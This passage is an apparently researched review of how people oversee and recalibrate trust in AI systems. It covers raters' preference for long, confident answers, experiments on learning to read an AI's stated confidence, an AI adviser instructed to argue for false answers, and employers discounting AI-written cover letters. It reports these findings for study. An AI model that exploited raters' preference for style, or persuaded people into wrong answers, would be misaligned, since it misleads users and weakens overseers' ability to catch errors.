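In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of whether an answer contained errors. Raters' overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency.

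Findeis and colleagues looked for such preferences in 10,000 conversations from Arena, dated June to August 2024. An AI model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and they compared these judgments with people's votes. They measured each trait's "strength" as

strength = agreement beyond chance × share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait.

Structured formatting scored 0.17, length 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Admitting uncertainty scored −0.05, meaning that when an answer admitted uncertainty, voters tended to choose the other one.

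A quality's score depends on how often two answers differ in it as well as on how much voters care about it, so the higher score for length (0.16, against 0.11 for correctness) does not show that voters care more about length. If answers differed in length in 90 per cent of pairs but in correctness in only 30 per cent, these scores would mean that, when there was a difference, voters chose the longer answer 59 per cent of the time and the more correct one 68 per cent of the time.

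Expertise seems to weaken the preference for length only a little. In another dataset, where several people judged the same answers, the strength of this preference was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts. It was 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, so replacing human raters with that model would not have removed the preference.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people say they want with what they reward. It used data from late 2023, in which 1,396 people said how much they valued various qualities in AI answers, then rated 29,347 answers on a scale from 1 to 100. On average, participants rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100. But the feature most strongly associated with their ratings of the answers was length, which the survey had not asked about. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same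 question scored 5.6 points higher, and one with more lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher.

Participants also considered longer answers more factual and informative, and they may have been right. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, so a longer one could easily have contained more useful facts. Chen and colleagues did not check whether any of the answers were true, so their results show that participants relied on length, but not that doing so misled them.

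### Accuracy against length

Fradkin, Si and Zervas used 115,396 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much accuracy, length and other features each affected people's choices when the rest stayed the same. A language model scored accuracy from 0 to 10, where a 6 or 7 allowed for a minor error or an unsupported claim.

Accuracy mattered most. The table gives the estimates for a user with average tastes who does not reject both answers. The last two rows come from adding the study's coefficients for length and accuracy. One standard deviation of length is roughly a threefold difference in tokens, judging by the spread of lengths in the data.

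| First answer | Second answer | How often the user chooses the first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 7 | Accuracy 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy 10 | Accuracy 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | Equally accurate | 60% |
| Accuracy 7, one standard deviation longer | Accuracy 10 | 52% |
| Accuracy 3, one standard deviation longer | Accuracy 10 | 29% |

Extra length can make up for a minor error but not for a serious one. Accuracy counted for less on the kinds of question where people tend to choose long, heavily formatted answers. An estimated 16 per cent of users gave accuracy no weight. This estimate assumes that nobody prefers less accurate answers. In a model that drops this assumption and fits the votes equally well, 10 per cent of users mildly prefer less accurate answers.

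The study found no general preference for assertive wording. It slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning, to 49 per cent, while tentative wording lowered it to 48 per cent. Preferences varied widely, and the estimates imply that about 45 per cent of users like assertive wording. This need not contradict Findeis and colleagues, who found that votes favoured confident answers but did not hold accuracy or length constant. Confident answers may have won partly because they were also longer or more accurate.

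Mistakes in the accuracy scores probably make accuracy look less important to users than it is. A second AI judge agreed with the first 81 per cent of the time about whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high, but it gave the same rating to fewer than half of the answers the first had rated middling. Arena's users choose to take part and to vote, and their tastes may differ from those of hired raters.

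### Are the raters in a trap?

The votes show that style influences people's choices, but not that people generally prefer worse answers. A user who is almost indifferent between a perfect answer and a longer one with a minor error resembles an animal in an equal-preference trap. But the harm is probably small, and a user who wants more detail may reasonably accept a minor error to get it. A severe trap would require people to prefer seriously wrong answers to good ones, and on average they reject the seriously wrong answers.

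Training on votes like these should therefore make models' answers more accurate as well as longer. The danger is greatest where raters cannot recognise errors, because the reward then depends on style and hardly at all on correctness. Developers can avoid this where a program can check the answer, as with code that has thorough tests or a formal proof. Elsewhere, the average preference for accuracy offers limited reassurance, because raters may choose the correct answer 70 per cent of the time on familiar questions but 50 per cent on specialist ones. In the constructed example, the same training would raise accuracy from 60 to 83 per cent on the familiar questions and lower it to 48 per cent on the specialist ones.

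## How fast people recalibrate when they see outcomes

An unreliable cue does lasting harm only if people keep relying on it. People who learn immediately whether each answer was correct can adjust to an overconfident AI within 50 answers. They have more trouble learning that high confidence means an answer is probably wrong, and some keep a habit after it stops working. This evidence comes from laboratory tasks with frequent errors and small rewards, so recalibration may be slower in ordinary use.

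### Learning to read an AI's confidence

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched coloured dots move on a screen for one second. They then saw a simulated AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence to the nearest 10 per cent, and judged whether the answer was correct. They immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

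The AI was right half the time for every participant, but each saw one of four patterns of confidence. The table gives the median confidence in each pattern and the share of trials in which participants correctly judged whether the AI's answer was right.

| Pattern | AI's confidence when right | AI's confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
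|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI became more suspicious of it and also better at telling its wrong answers from its correct ones, so both their calibration and their discrimination improved. At first they believed 62 per cent of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials they believed only 19 per cent of the wrong answers, while accepting 92 per cent of the correct ones.

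With the reversed pattern, participants at first did worse than chance, accepting 68 per cent of the wrong answers and only 51 per cent of the correct ones, as in a severe trap. By the end they accepted 35 per cent of the wrong answers and 73 per cent of the correct ones.

The signal was unusually clear. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97 per cent of the answers correctly. The confidence scores had a discrimination of more than 0.99, compared with at most 0.78 for the models' internal confidence in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. People take longer to learn a weaker cue because it is often wrong even when they read it properly.

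### What one confident error does

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model of two steps. A person first translates the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into a perceived accuracy, *v*:

log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)].

The expressions in brackets are odds, and their logarithm is 0 at 50 per cent, about 2.2 at 90 per cent and about −2.2 at 10 per cent. Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every level of confidence. Sensitivity, *w*, measures how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value, someone with *w* = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative *w* reads high confidence as a sign of error.

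The person then sees the outcome, *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference between the outcome and the expectation, *g* − *v*, is the prediction error, and it changes both quantities:

new *b* = *b* + α × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + α × (*g* − *v*) × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)].

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning. The learning rate, α, sets how much the person adjusts after one outcome. In the full model, α can differ between *b* and *w*, and between right and wrong answers.

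On average, participants started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so they would have given an answer stated with 90 per cent confidence an 89 per cent chance of being right. If that answer is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With a learning rate of 0.18 throughout, *b* falls to 0.44 and *w* to 0.34. They would then give the next answer stated with 90 per cent confidence only a 76 per cent chance of being right. The table shows how perceived accuracy changes at three levels of confidence.

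| AI's stated confidence | Perceived accuracy at the start | After one correct answer at 90% | After one wrong answer at 90% | After three wrong answers at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 90% | 76% | 44% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% | 61% | 55% |
| 10% | 29% | 27% | 43% | 65% |

A confident error moves this person by 13 points, but a confident success moves them by only one because they expected it. It takes about six correct answers at the same confidence to undo one error. After three errors in a row, *w* is negative and the person trusts hesitant answers more than confident ones.

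The rate of 0.18 is only an illustration, roughly where Li and Steyvers centred their assumptions before fitting the model. The rates they estimated for different groups and outcomes ranged from below 0.05 to 0.55. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (0.46) than after correct ones (0.29). Over the 50 trials, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose to nearly 3.

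These averages imply a change in how confident the AI must sound before people believe its answer. With the starting values, a person believes any answer stated with more than about 30 per cent confidence. With the final values for the overconfident AI, the threshold is about 66 per cent, not far from the best threshold of 75 per cent. The model matched 75 per cent of participants' individual decisions, so it describes average learning better than it predicts any one choice.

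People can also overreact to confident errors. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confidently wrong predictions reduced people's trust over many later interactions, which worsened their performance with the system. When the errors affected only one type of input, people mainly lost trust in the system's predictions for that type. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), feedback generally raised people's trust and performance, because the AI was better than they were on average. But after trusting the AI backfired in one case, they trusted it less and made larger errors in the next.

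### When high confidence means error

Li and Steyvers counted participants as learners if they correctly judged more than 60 per cent of the last 20 answers. In the reversed group, 44 per cent did not meet this standard, compared with under 15 per cent in each of the other groups. The standard is rough, since a person who guessed every time would pass it 13 per cent of the time, and a person whose true accuracy was 70 per cent would fail it 23 per cent of the time. But these errors affect all four groups, so they cannot explain such a large gap.

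The people who did not learn had mostly stopped following the AI's confidence. Both groups had started with positive sensitivity, but by the end the non-learners averaged 0.01 and the learners averaged −2.15. On average, the non-learners no longer preferred the answers that were more often wrong, but they had not learned to prefer the others. An overseer in this position has escaped the severe trap but does not use the information in the reversed cue. An average near zero could also hide a few people who still trusted high confidence and a few who had begun to distrust it.

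According to the fitted model, learners changed their sensitivity about three times as fast as non-learners after correct answers and over 30 times as fast after wrong ones. Li and Steyvers estimated these rates from the same choices they used to divide participants into groups, so the rates describe the difference between the groups more than they explain it.

The earlier evidence on stated confidence suggests that reversed confidence is less common than confidence that is inflated but still informative. Participants corrected well for inflation.

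### Learning to distrust what is easy to read

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tried to reverse people's tendency to believe statements that are easier to process. Participants judged statements whose truth was obvious, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and received feedback after each one. The true statements always appeared in pale print, and the false ones in high-contrast print that was easier to read. When participants then judged more difficult statements without feedback, they tended to believe the ones in pale print. They also became more inclined to believe new statements than repeated ones, although the training had involved only contrast.

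The experiment supports the view that people trust fluent statements because they have learned that such statements are usually true. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) connect this view with Brunswik's work on cues, the source of the lens model. In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl add that people feel fluency automatically but do not interpret it automatically. A reader may be unable to stop a polished answer from feeling easy to read, but can learn not to treat that feeling as evidence of truth.

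In later experiments with the same procedure, participants' response to familiarity was harder to retrain than their response to contrast. When all the false statements in the training were ones participants had already seen, they classified them correctly while they received feedback, but tended to believe repeated statements again once it stopped. When participants trained on contrast later judged statements that varied in both contrast and repetition, they reversed only their response to contrast.

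Unkelbach's participants had two advantages over someone reading a chatbot's answers. They already knew which training statements were true, and every false statement carried the cue. An overseer often consults a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and the chatbot's correct answers are usually polished too.

### Habits that outlast a change

Li and Steyvers kept each AI's pattern the same throughout, so participants had to overcome habits from outside the experiment but never had to unlearn anything they had learned during it. Speekenbrink and Shanks (2010) studied this kind of unlearning in *Learning in a changing environment*. In three experiments, participants used cues to predict an outcome while the relation between the cues and the outcome changed. They responded to both sudden and gradual changes and showed good insight into what they had learned.

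Other research is less encouraging. An annotated bibliography from the Brunswik Society (2022) describes an early study in which people learned from several cues slowly and inefficiently, with large differences between individuals. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) describes an experiment in which 38 per cent of participants kept buying a piece of information that was costly and objectively useless.

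Bröder and Schiffer (2006) studied habits directly by having participants repeatedly choose which of three companies' shares would do best. Before each choice, participants could buy up to four facts about each company, and every fact cost 4 per cent of the payoff. In one environment, participants earned more by looking at the most reliable kind of fact and stopping as soon as it favoured one company. In the other, they earned more by buying more facts and weighing them together. After 80 choices, half of the participants switched to the other environment and made 80 more.

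*The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) reanalysed the data and estimated which strategy each participant had used. The table shows the share of participants who used the better strategy in the second half.

| Better strategy in the second half | Participants who stayed in the same environment | Participants whose environment had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first decisive fact | 77% | 65% |
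| Weigh many facts together | 70% | 27% |

By this analysis, people who had learned to look at little rarely went back to looking at more. In the original analysis, which allowed for more ways of weighing facts together, people clung slightly more to the thorough strategies. In both analyses, many participants kept to a routine that no longer suited the environment, but the analyses differ on which routine was harder to give up. They therefore don't settle whether overseers learn to stop checking more easily than they learn to start again. Bröder and Newell report that a hint about the change, given to half of the participants whose environment changed, helped only marginally.

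Rieskamp's explanation is that people seldom try the alternative. In this theory, each strategy has an expectancy that grows with the payoffs it brings, and

probability of using strategy A = expectancy of A / (expectancy of A + expectancy of B).

Suppose an overseer can either accept an answer or check it, and past payoffs have given accepting an expectancy of 90 and checking one of 10, so the overseer checks one answer in ten. If the model then becomes less reliable, checking becomes the better strategy, but the overseer still skips it nine times out of ten and learns nothing new about how well it works. With the values Rieskamp estimated for people who had learned to stop early, the better strategy would have become the more likely choice only about 100 choices after the experiment ended. The participants adapted somewhat faster than the theory predicts.

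The same idea may explain why Speekenbrink and Shanks found people more responsive. Participants in a prediction task see how the cues relate to the outcome, whatever they predict. Bröder and Schiffer's participants saw only the facts they had paid for, so those who bought one fact could not learn how the others related to the outcome. Similarly, an overseer who never opens a citation will not notice if the sources stop supporting the claims.

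### The belief update gate

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how people's beliefs about an AI change after each outcome. The 240 participants used a simulated AI for ten rounds each of three tasks. It was right 30 per cent of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60 per cent at planning a day's travel and 90 per cent at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or leave it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

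The researchers compared these estimates with what Bayes' theorem requires:

expected accuracy = (*S* × *p* + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures),

where *p* is the person's belief at the start of the task and *S* is the number of earlier observations that this belief is worth. Suppose someone starts at 70 per cent, with *S* = 10, and then sees the AI get three grammar questions right and seven wrong. The belief should fall to (7 + 3) / 20, or 50 per cent. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the theorem requires, which would leave this person at 60 per cent. The AI's true accuracy was 30 per cent, so ten outcomes would have been too few even for a perfect learner who started with that much trust.

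Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A participant who ended one task with 10 points more trust in the AI began the next with 3 or 4 points more, although the AI's accuracy at one task did not predict its accuracy at another.

In August 2026 the same researchers reanalysed these data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that the average combined two very different kinds of response. After 67.3 per cent of outcomes, participants gave exactly the same estimate as before. When they did change it, they moved on average 95 per cent as far as Bayes' theorem requires, compared with 49 per cent across all outcomes. The researchers use the term "belief update gate" for whether an estimate changes at all. A person who looks like a slow learner on average may make no change after most outcomes and a nearly full one after the rest.

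The 95 per cent figure comes only from cases in which people changed their estimates, so it does not show that they would learn almost perfectly if they were made to update every time. An unchanged estimate is also not always a mistake. Someone who gives the AI a 90 per cent chance, with *S* = 10, should move to 90.9 per cent after a success, and would report 90 again if they round to the nearest five. After a failure they should drop to 82 per cent, a change that rounding would not hide.

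Some of the missing changes do seem to reflect a failure to learn. Participants who never changed an estimate in all 30 rounds saw outcomes about as surprising as those everyone else saw, but their average error was 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. Among participants who changed at least one estimate, the average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Familiarity with AI, confidence and a general tendency to trust automation did not reliably predict whose estimates would stay the same during a task.

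Biswas and colleagues distinguish three ways recalibration can fail: feedback may not change a person's belief, may change it too little, or may change it without changing the person's reliance on the AI. For example, three overseers might accept a model's answers because they think it is right 80 per cent of the time, when they should stop if its accuracy falls below 60 per cent. If its accuracy then drops to 50 per cent, the first might still believe it is 80, the second might have lowered their estimate to 70, and the third might know it is 50 but keep accepting the answers out of habit. Their recorded decisions would be the same, but more evidence would help only the first two.

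In the original experiment, participants' beliefs about the AI strongly predicted whether they left a question to it, which suggests that the last kind of failure was not the most common one. But the reanalysis did not model belief and reliance together, so it does not show how often one changed without the other.

### Stakes, rare errors and changing models

Li and Steyvers paid participants one cent for each correct judgment, so judging perfectly over 50 trials earned about 25 cents more than guessing. Some participants who never worked out the reversed pattern may not have thought it worth the effort, and a doctor or lawyer with more to lose might try harder. But professionals also work under time pressure and have other demands on their attention, so higher stakes may not make them learn faster.

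Errors were also far more common than they are with the best current models. A participant in that experiment saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time, its user will need more than 800 answers to see as many. In 50 answers, the user can expect one or two errors and has a 22 per cent chance of seeing none.

Rare errors also make a change in reliability hard to notice. If polished answers used to be right 86 per cent of the time and are now right 70 per cent, a person needs to see about 33 outcomes before the drop clearly exceeds what chance would produce (two standard errors). A fall from 99 to 97 per cent triples the number of errors but takes about 290 outcomes to detect by that standard. These figures assume the person learns every outcome. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to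 an adviser's quality only when they received the correct answers.

Li and Steyvers' participants also had only one cue to learn about, whereas a chatbot's answer may be fluent, long, confident and full of citations at the same time. When such an answer proves wrong, a person can't tell from the outcome which of these features was misleading. If the learning rule above were extended to several cues, the person would trust all of them less, including any that were still valid. To tell the features apart, they would need to see answers in which the features appear separately. *Cue Competition Effects* reports that when one cue became more valid, people used another less, even though the two were statistically independent. A good new cue might therefore help an overseer by drawing attention away from one that has failed, but it could equally draw attention away from one that still works.

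In many workplaces it is also unclear who deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser and sometimes also an AI that caught the adviser's mistakes. The mistakes lowered trust in the adviser, but catching them did not raise trust in the AI. Participants gave their ratings after a single session, so the study does not show whether the AI would have earned more trust over time.

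None of the simulated AIs changed while people were learning about a task, but developers replace real models every few months. What a person has learned about one model can then be worse than knowing nothing. If Li and Steyvers' underconfident AI replaced their overconfident one without notice after a participant had finished 50 trials, an answer stated with 50 per cent confidence would almost certainly be correct. With the average values learned from the old AI, the participant would give that answer a 13 per cent chance of being right, while a newcomer would give it 65 per cent.

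## What happens when outcomes are hidden, late or rare

In most experiments on recalibration, people learned within seconds whether an answer was right. Outside the laboratory, overseers may find out months later or never. When researchers withheld the outcomes, people followed an AI adviser about as often when it had always been wrong as when it had always been right. But employers on a freelancing website began to give less weight to tailored cover letters within a month of the launch of an AI tool that wrote them, even though few of these employers hired often enough to learn from results.

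### Four steps at which learning can fail

In *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, Greggor and colleagues divide learning into four steps: an animal perceives a cue, responds to it, experiences an outcome and adjusts its behaviour. Learning can fail at any of these steps, so an animal that can learn may still stay in a trap.

An animal cannot learn from a cue it does not notice. In cloudy water, fathead minnows cannot see new predators well enough to learn to avoid them. Animals can also ignore a cue because they never needed it, such as signs of a predator on an island that had none. An overseer who has relied on calculators and spreadsheets for decades may similarly have no habit of looking for signs that a computer's answer is wrong.

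Some choices leave no chance to do better next time. A northern quoll, an Australian marsupial, can die from eating one large cane toad, and some animals choose where to lay their eggs only once in their lives. Similarly, someone who represents themselves in their only lawsuit and cites cases that a chatbot invented may learn a great deal but have no later case in which to use it, whereas a law firm files documents every week and can apply what it learns.

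An animal may also be absent when the outcome occurs. Frogs often leave a pond after laying their eggs. If a warmer climate makes the pond dry out early, the tadpoles die, but the mother never finds out and has no reason to choose a deeper pond next time. Paid raters are in much the same position, since they score an answer and move on to the next. An analyst who approves an AI-written summary for another department may likewise never hear about an error that surfaces there months later.

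Finally, an animal may experience a bad outcome and not change its behaviour. If an option's rewards have always varied, a run of poor results looks like bad luck. For example, a chatbot that is wrong a fifth of the time will make three or more errors in ten answers about a third of the time. A person used to this chatbot therefore has little reason to think it has got worse after seeing three errors, although the same errors would alarm someone used to a more reliable system.

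### Learning from last year's ponds

Late information can mislead if conditions have changed by the time it arrives. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy...*, studied red-necked grebes, diving birds that nest on fish ponds in eastern Poland. Farmers stocked some ponds with newly hatched fish, which became plentiful food by the time the chicks needed it. Other ponds, stocked with year-old fish, held enough small fish to attract adult birds in spring, but the fish soon grew too big for chicks to swallow and left little other prey, so many broods failed.

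The grebes did learn from their losses. After a season on a bad pond, they moved to another pond in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 12 of 53 after a season on a good one. Of the 33 new ponds, 25 had been good the year before. But the farmers often changed the fish between years, so some birds that had left a bad pond settled on one that had just become bad.

If a share *s* of the ponds changes quality each year, and good and bad ponds are equally likely to change, a pond that was good last year is still good with probability 1 − *s*. The observed share ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, depending on the place and the year. Last year's quality is a valid cue at 20 per cent, uninformative at 50 per cent and reversed at 100 per cent. An organisation that reviews its AI system's errors once a year has the same problem if the developer replaces the model between reviews.

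### An adviser that is never right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people do not learn the outcomes. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

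The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. It defended the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Participants learned the outcomes | Adviser always right before | Adviser half right before | Adviser never right before |
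|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, 106 students | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, 97 students | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI, 140 online adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another person, 123 online adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The choice of the last question explains much of the difference between experiments. In the first two, it was a question the participant had felt very unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every switch was a mistake.

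The third experiment is the strongest test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned people to learn the outcomes or not. People who learned the outcomes followed the adviser with the bad record much less often than the one with the good record. People who did not learn the outcomes followed the adviser with the bad record slightly more often, though chance could explain that difference.

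Feedback also made people more likely to follow a good adviser when it was wrong. Two thirds of those who had seen the adviser be right four times gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38 per cent of those who had the same adviser but never learned that it was right. The first group's increased trust was a sensible response to the adviser's record.

People who never learned that their adviser was always wrong gave up their own answer 48 per cent of the time, which resembles an equal-preference trap. They could have kept that answer without penalty and been right. They could even have exploited the adviser, because when a question has two answers and the adviser always defends the wrong one, the other is correct.

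Trust seems to have been high from the start and to have fallen only when people saw errors, so people who did not see outcomes had little reason to lose it. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it. A perfect record raised this only to 90 per cent by the last conversation, and the increase was not statistically significant.

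Participants without feedback still noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it defended the correct answer and 48 per cent when it defended the wrong one. But people who resisted its false claims were no warier of it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

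Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. They switched less often, but feedback had a similar effect. With feedback, 25 per cent followed a hint from a source with a perfect record and 6 per cent followed one from a source that was never right. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. People can therefore learn how good a source is without conversation if they see the outcomes. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking resisted the AI better, but those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject did not.

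The experiments exaggerate the danger in some respects. The researchers chose hard questions, and participants in the first two experiments initially got 49 per cent right, about the same as guessing. The researchers did not let participants look anything up, though doing so is often an overseer's best option, and did not pay them for correct answers. The advisers were older models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, instructed to argue for false answers. Assistants in common use are not wrong every time, and their errors may come with a hedge or a contradiction.

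The evidence that people fail to adjust without feedback also comes only from students at one American university, who each had five short conversations in a single session. Online adults took part only in the fourth experiment, where everyone learned the outcomes. Over months of use, a person would have more chances to catch an assistant's errors in other ways.

### How many errors an overseer sees

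Overseers who do check answers may still see too few errors to learn from. The number of outputs it takes, on average, to find a given number of errors is

outputs = errors found / (error rate × share checked).

If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong and an overseer checks one in ten, finding ten errors takes 10 / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5,000 outputs. About 100 of these are wrong, so the overseer finds 10 and accepts the other 90. At 40 outputs a day, 5,000 outputs take 125 working days, or about six months.

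| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs needed to find ten errors, checking all | Checking one in ten | Checking one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

These figures assume that every check finds the error if there is one. If checks miss half of the errors, all the figures double.

Errors take longer to find in a more accurate model, but the model also does less harm. Ten errors take four times as long to appear at an error rate of 0.5 per cent as at 2 per cent, but the overseer accepts no more errors in that time. Rare errors become a serious problem when each one is very harmful, or when the error rate rises and nobody notices. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 99 to 97 per cent takes about 290 known outcomes, so an overseer who checks one output in ten needs about 2,900 outputs to detect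 it.

Overseers can also misjudge a cue if they check only the outputs that show it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers sound confident and 100 sound hesitant, and that 2 per cent of each kind are wrong. An overseer who checks only the hesitant answers will find about two errors. This may seem to confirm that hesitation is a sign of error, although confident answers are wrong just as often and account for 18 of the 20 errors. To learn whether a cue is valid, the overseer has to compare outcomes with and without it.

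### Employers and AI-written cover letters

The best field evidence of fast adjustment comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short remote jobs. In April 2023 it launched a tool that wrote a cover letter for a specific job with one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans had access, and employers could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) analysed 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023.

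They measured how closely each letter was tailored to the job by comparing its words with those of the advertisement. Each word received a weight equal to its frequency in the text multiplied by a factor that was larger for words that few other texts used. Tailoring was then

Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²),

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the weights of word *i* in the advertisement and the letter. The result is 0 if the two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. A letter that mentions "horizontal scrolling" because the advertisement does so scores higher than one that offers only general experience.

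Before the launch, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored had about a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of a callback, in which the employer opens a private chat with the applicant. Only about 7 per cent of applications led to a callback, so this difference is noticeable. After the launch, the association between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent. The decline began in the first month and lasted to the end of the study. The association between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

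The tool wrote about 17 per cent of the letters sent after its launch, and workers submitted most of these within a minute. The association between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70 per cent in letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent in the others. Employers may therefore have recognised some of the AI-written letters, but they also gave less weight to tailoring in general. Workers may have written some of the other letters with ChatGPT, which the researchers could not observe.

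The response to tailoring fell by 51 per cent among employers who had hired on the site before the launch, compared with 28.5 per cent among those who had not. Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, which the site calculates from past work and reviews and which AI could not easily produce. The association between these scores and callbacks rose by 22 per cent.

This change in reliance seems to have been justified, because *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that tailored letters no longer indicated good workers. The study looked at programming jobs on the same site and used a language model to judge how well each application fitted the job. Before language models were widely used, applicants who put in more effort tended to write better-fitting applications, and effort predicted whether they would complete the job. Employers valued a one-standard-deviation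 improvement in fit as much as a $26 lower price. After language models became widely used, a better-fitting application no longer predicted successful completion, and employers became much less willing to pay for it.

Together, the two studies cover both sides of the lens model, showing that the cue lost its validity and that people relied on it less. This counts against the premise that people do not adjust in time. However, employers still gave tailoring about half its former weight when choosing whom to contact. Some may have remained misled, or they may have had other reasons to prefer a letter that discussed the job.

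### The cost of losing a good cue

Employers who stop relying on a failed cue still lack the information it used to provide. Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of this loss by simulating the market as it was before language models, but with applications that contained no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, and the total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1 per cent.

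The able workers lost out partly because they tended to need higher pay to take a job. Once they could no longer show their ability in writing, employers chose more on price. Reputation was a poor substitute, since it and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the estimated differences in ability.

Cui and colleagues found no clear change in wages, or in how many jobs were filled or completed, in the months after the launch. This does not contradict the simulation, which removed the cue entirely, whereas real employers still used it to some extent. The simulation also holds fixed every other effect of AI, such as making workers more productive. Its main prediction is about who gets hired, and figures for the whole market can fail to show a loss to able workers.

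### What employers could see

Cui and colleagues doubt that employers learned mainly from outcomes, because few hired repeatedly. But the average job attracted about 51 applications, so an employer could notice that many letters had suddenly become well tailored. Experienced employers also knew what earlier applications had looked like. News about ChatGPT gave all employers another reason to be suspicious. The site also displayed reputation scores alongside the letters.

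A cue that nearly every option carries cannot help anyone choose between them, and an overseer can notice this without checking individual answers. At best, every correct answer carries the cue, so

P(correct given the cue) ≤ P(correct) / P(cue).

If 70 per cent of a chatbot's answers are correct and 98 per cent are polished, a polished answer has at most a 71 per cent chance of being correct. An overseer who knows the chatbot's overall accuracy and sees that almost all its answers are polished can conclude that polish is weak evidence that a particular answer is correct.

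Most users are less likely than employers to notice this, because they usually see one answer at a time. They may also compare that answer with human writing, where polish still varies and is informative. Someone who began using chatbots recently never saw less polished ones, unlike an employer who remembers the old cover letters.

Reviewers also cannot tell that a cue has reversed from how often it appears. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 65 per cent were polished when polish was a valid cue and 69 per cent when it was a reversed one. The two situations look almost the same to someone who never learns which answers are correct.

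### Why excess distrust can last

People can also avoid an AI system that would help them, and this error is hard to correct because they stop seeing its successes. Goumas, Boogert and colleagues (2022), in *Predator or provider?*, modelled a similar problem in wild animals that meet people. Some people are dangerous, some offer food and the rest do nothing. When an animal stays near a person, it updates its chance of avoiding people in future:

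new chance = old chance × (1 − *W*) + *L* × *W*,

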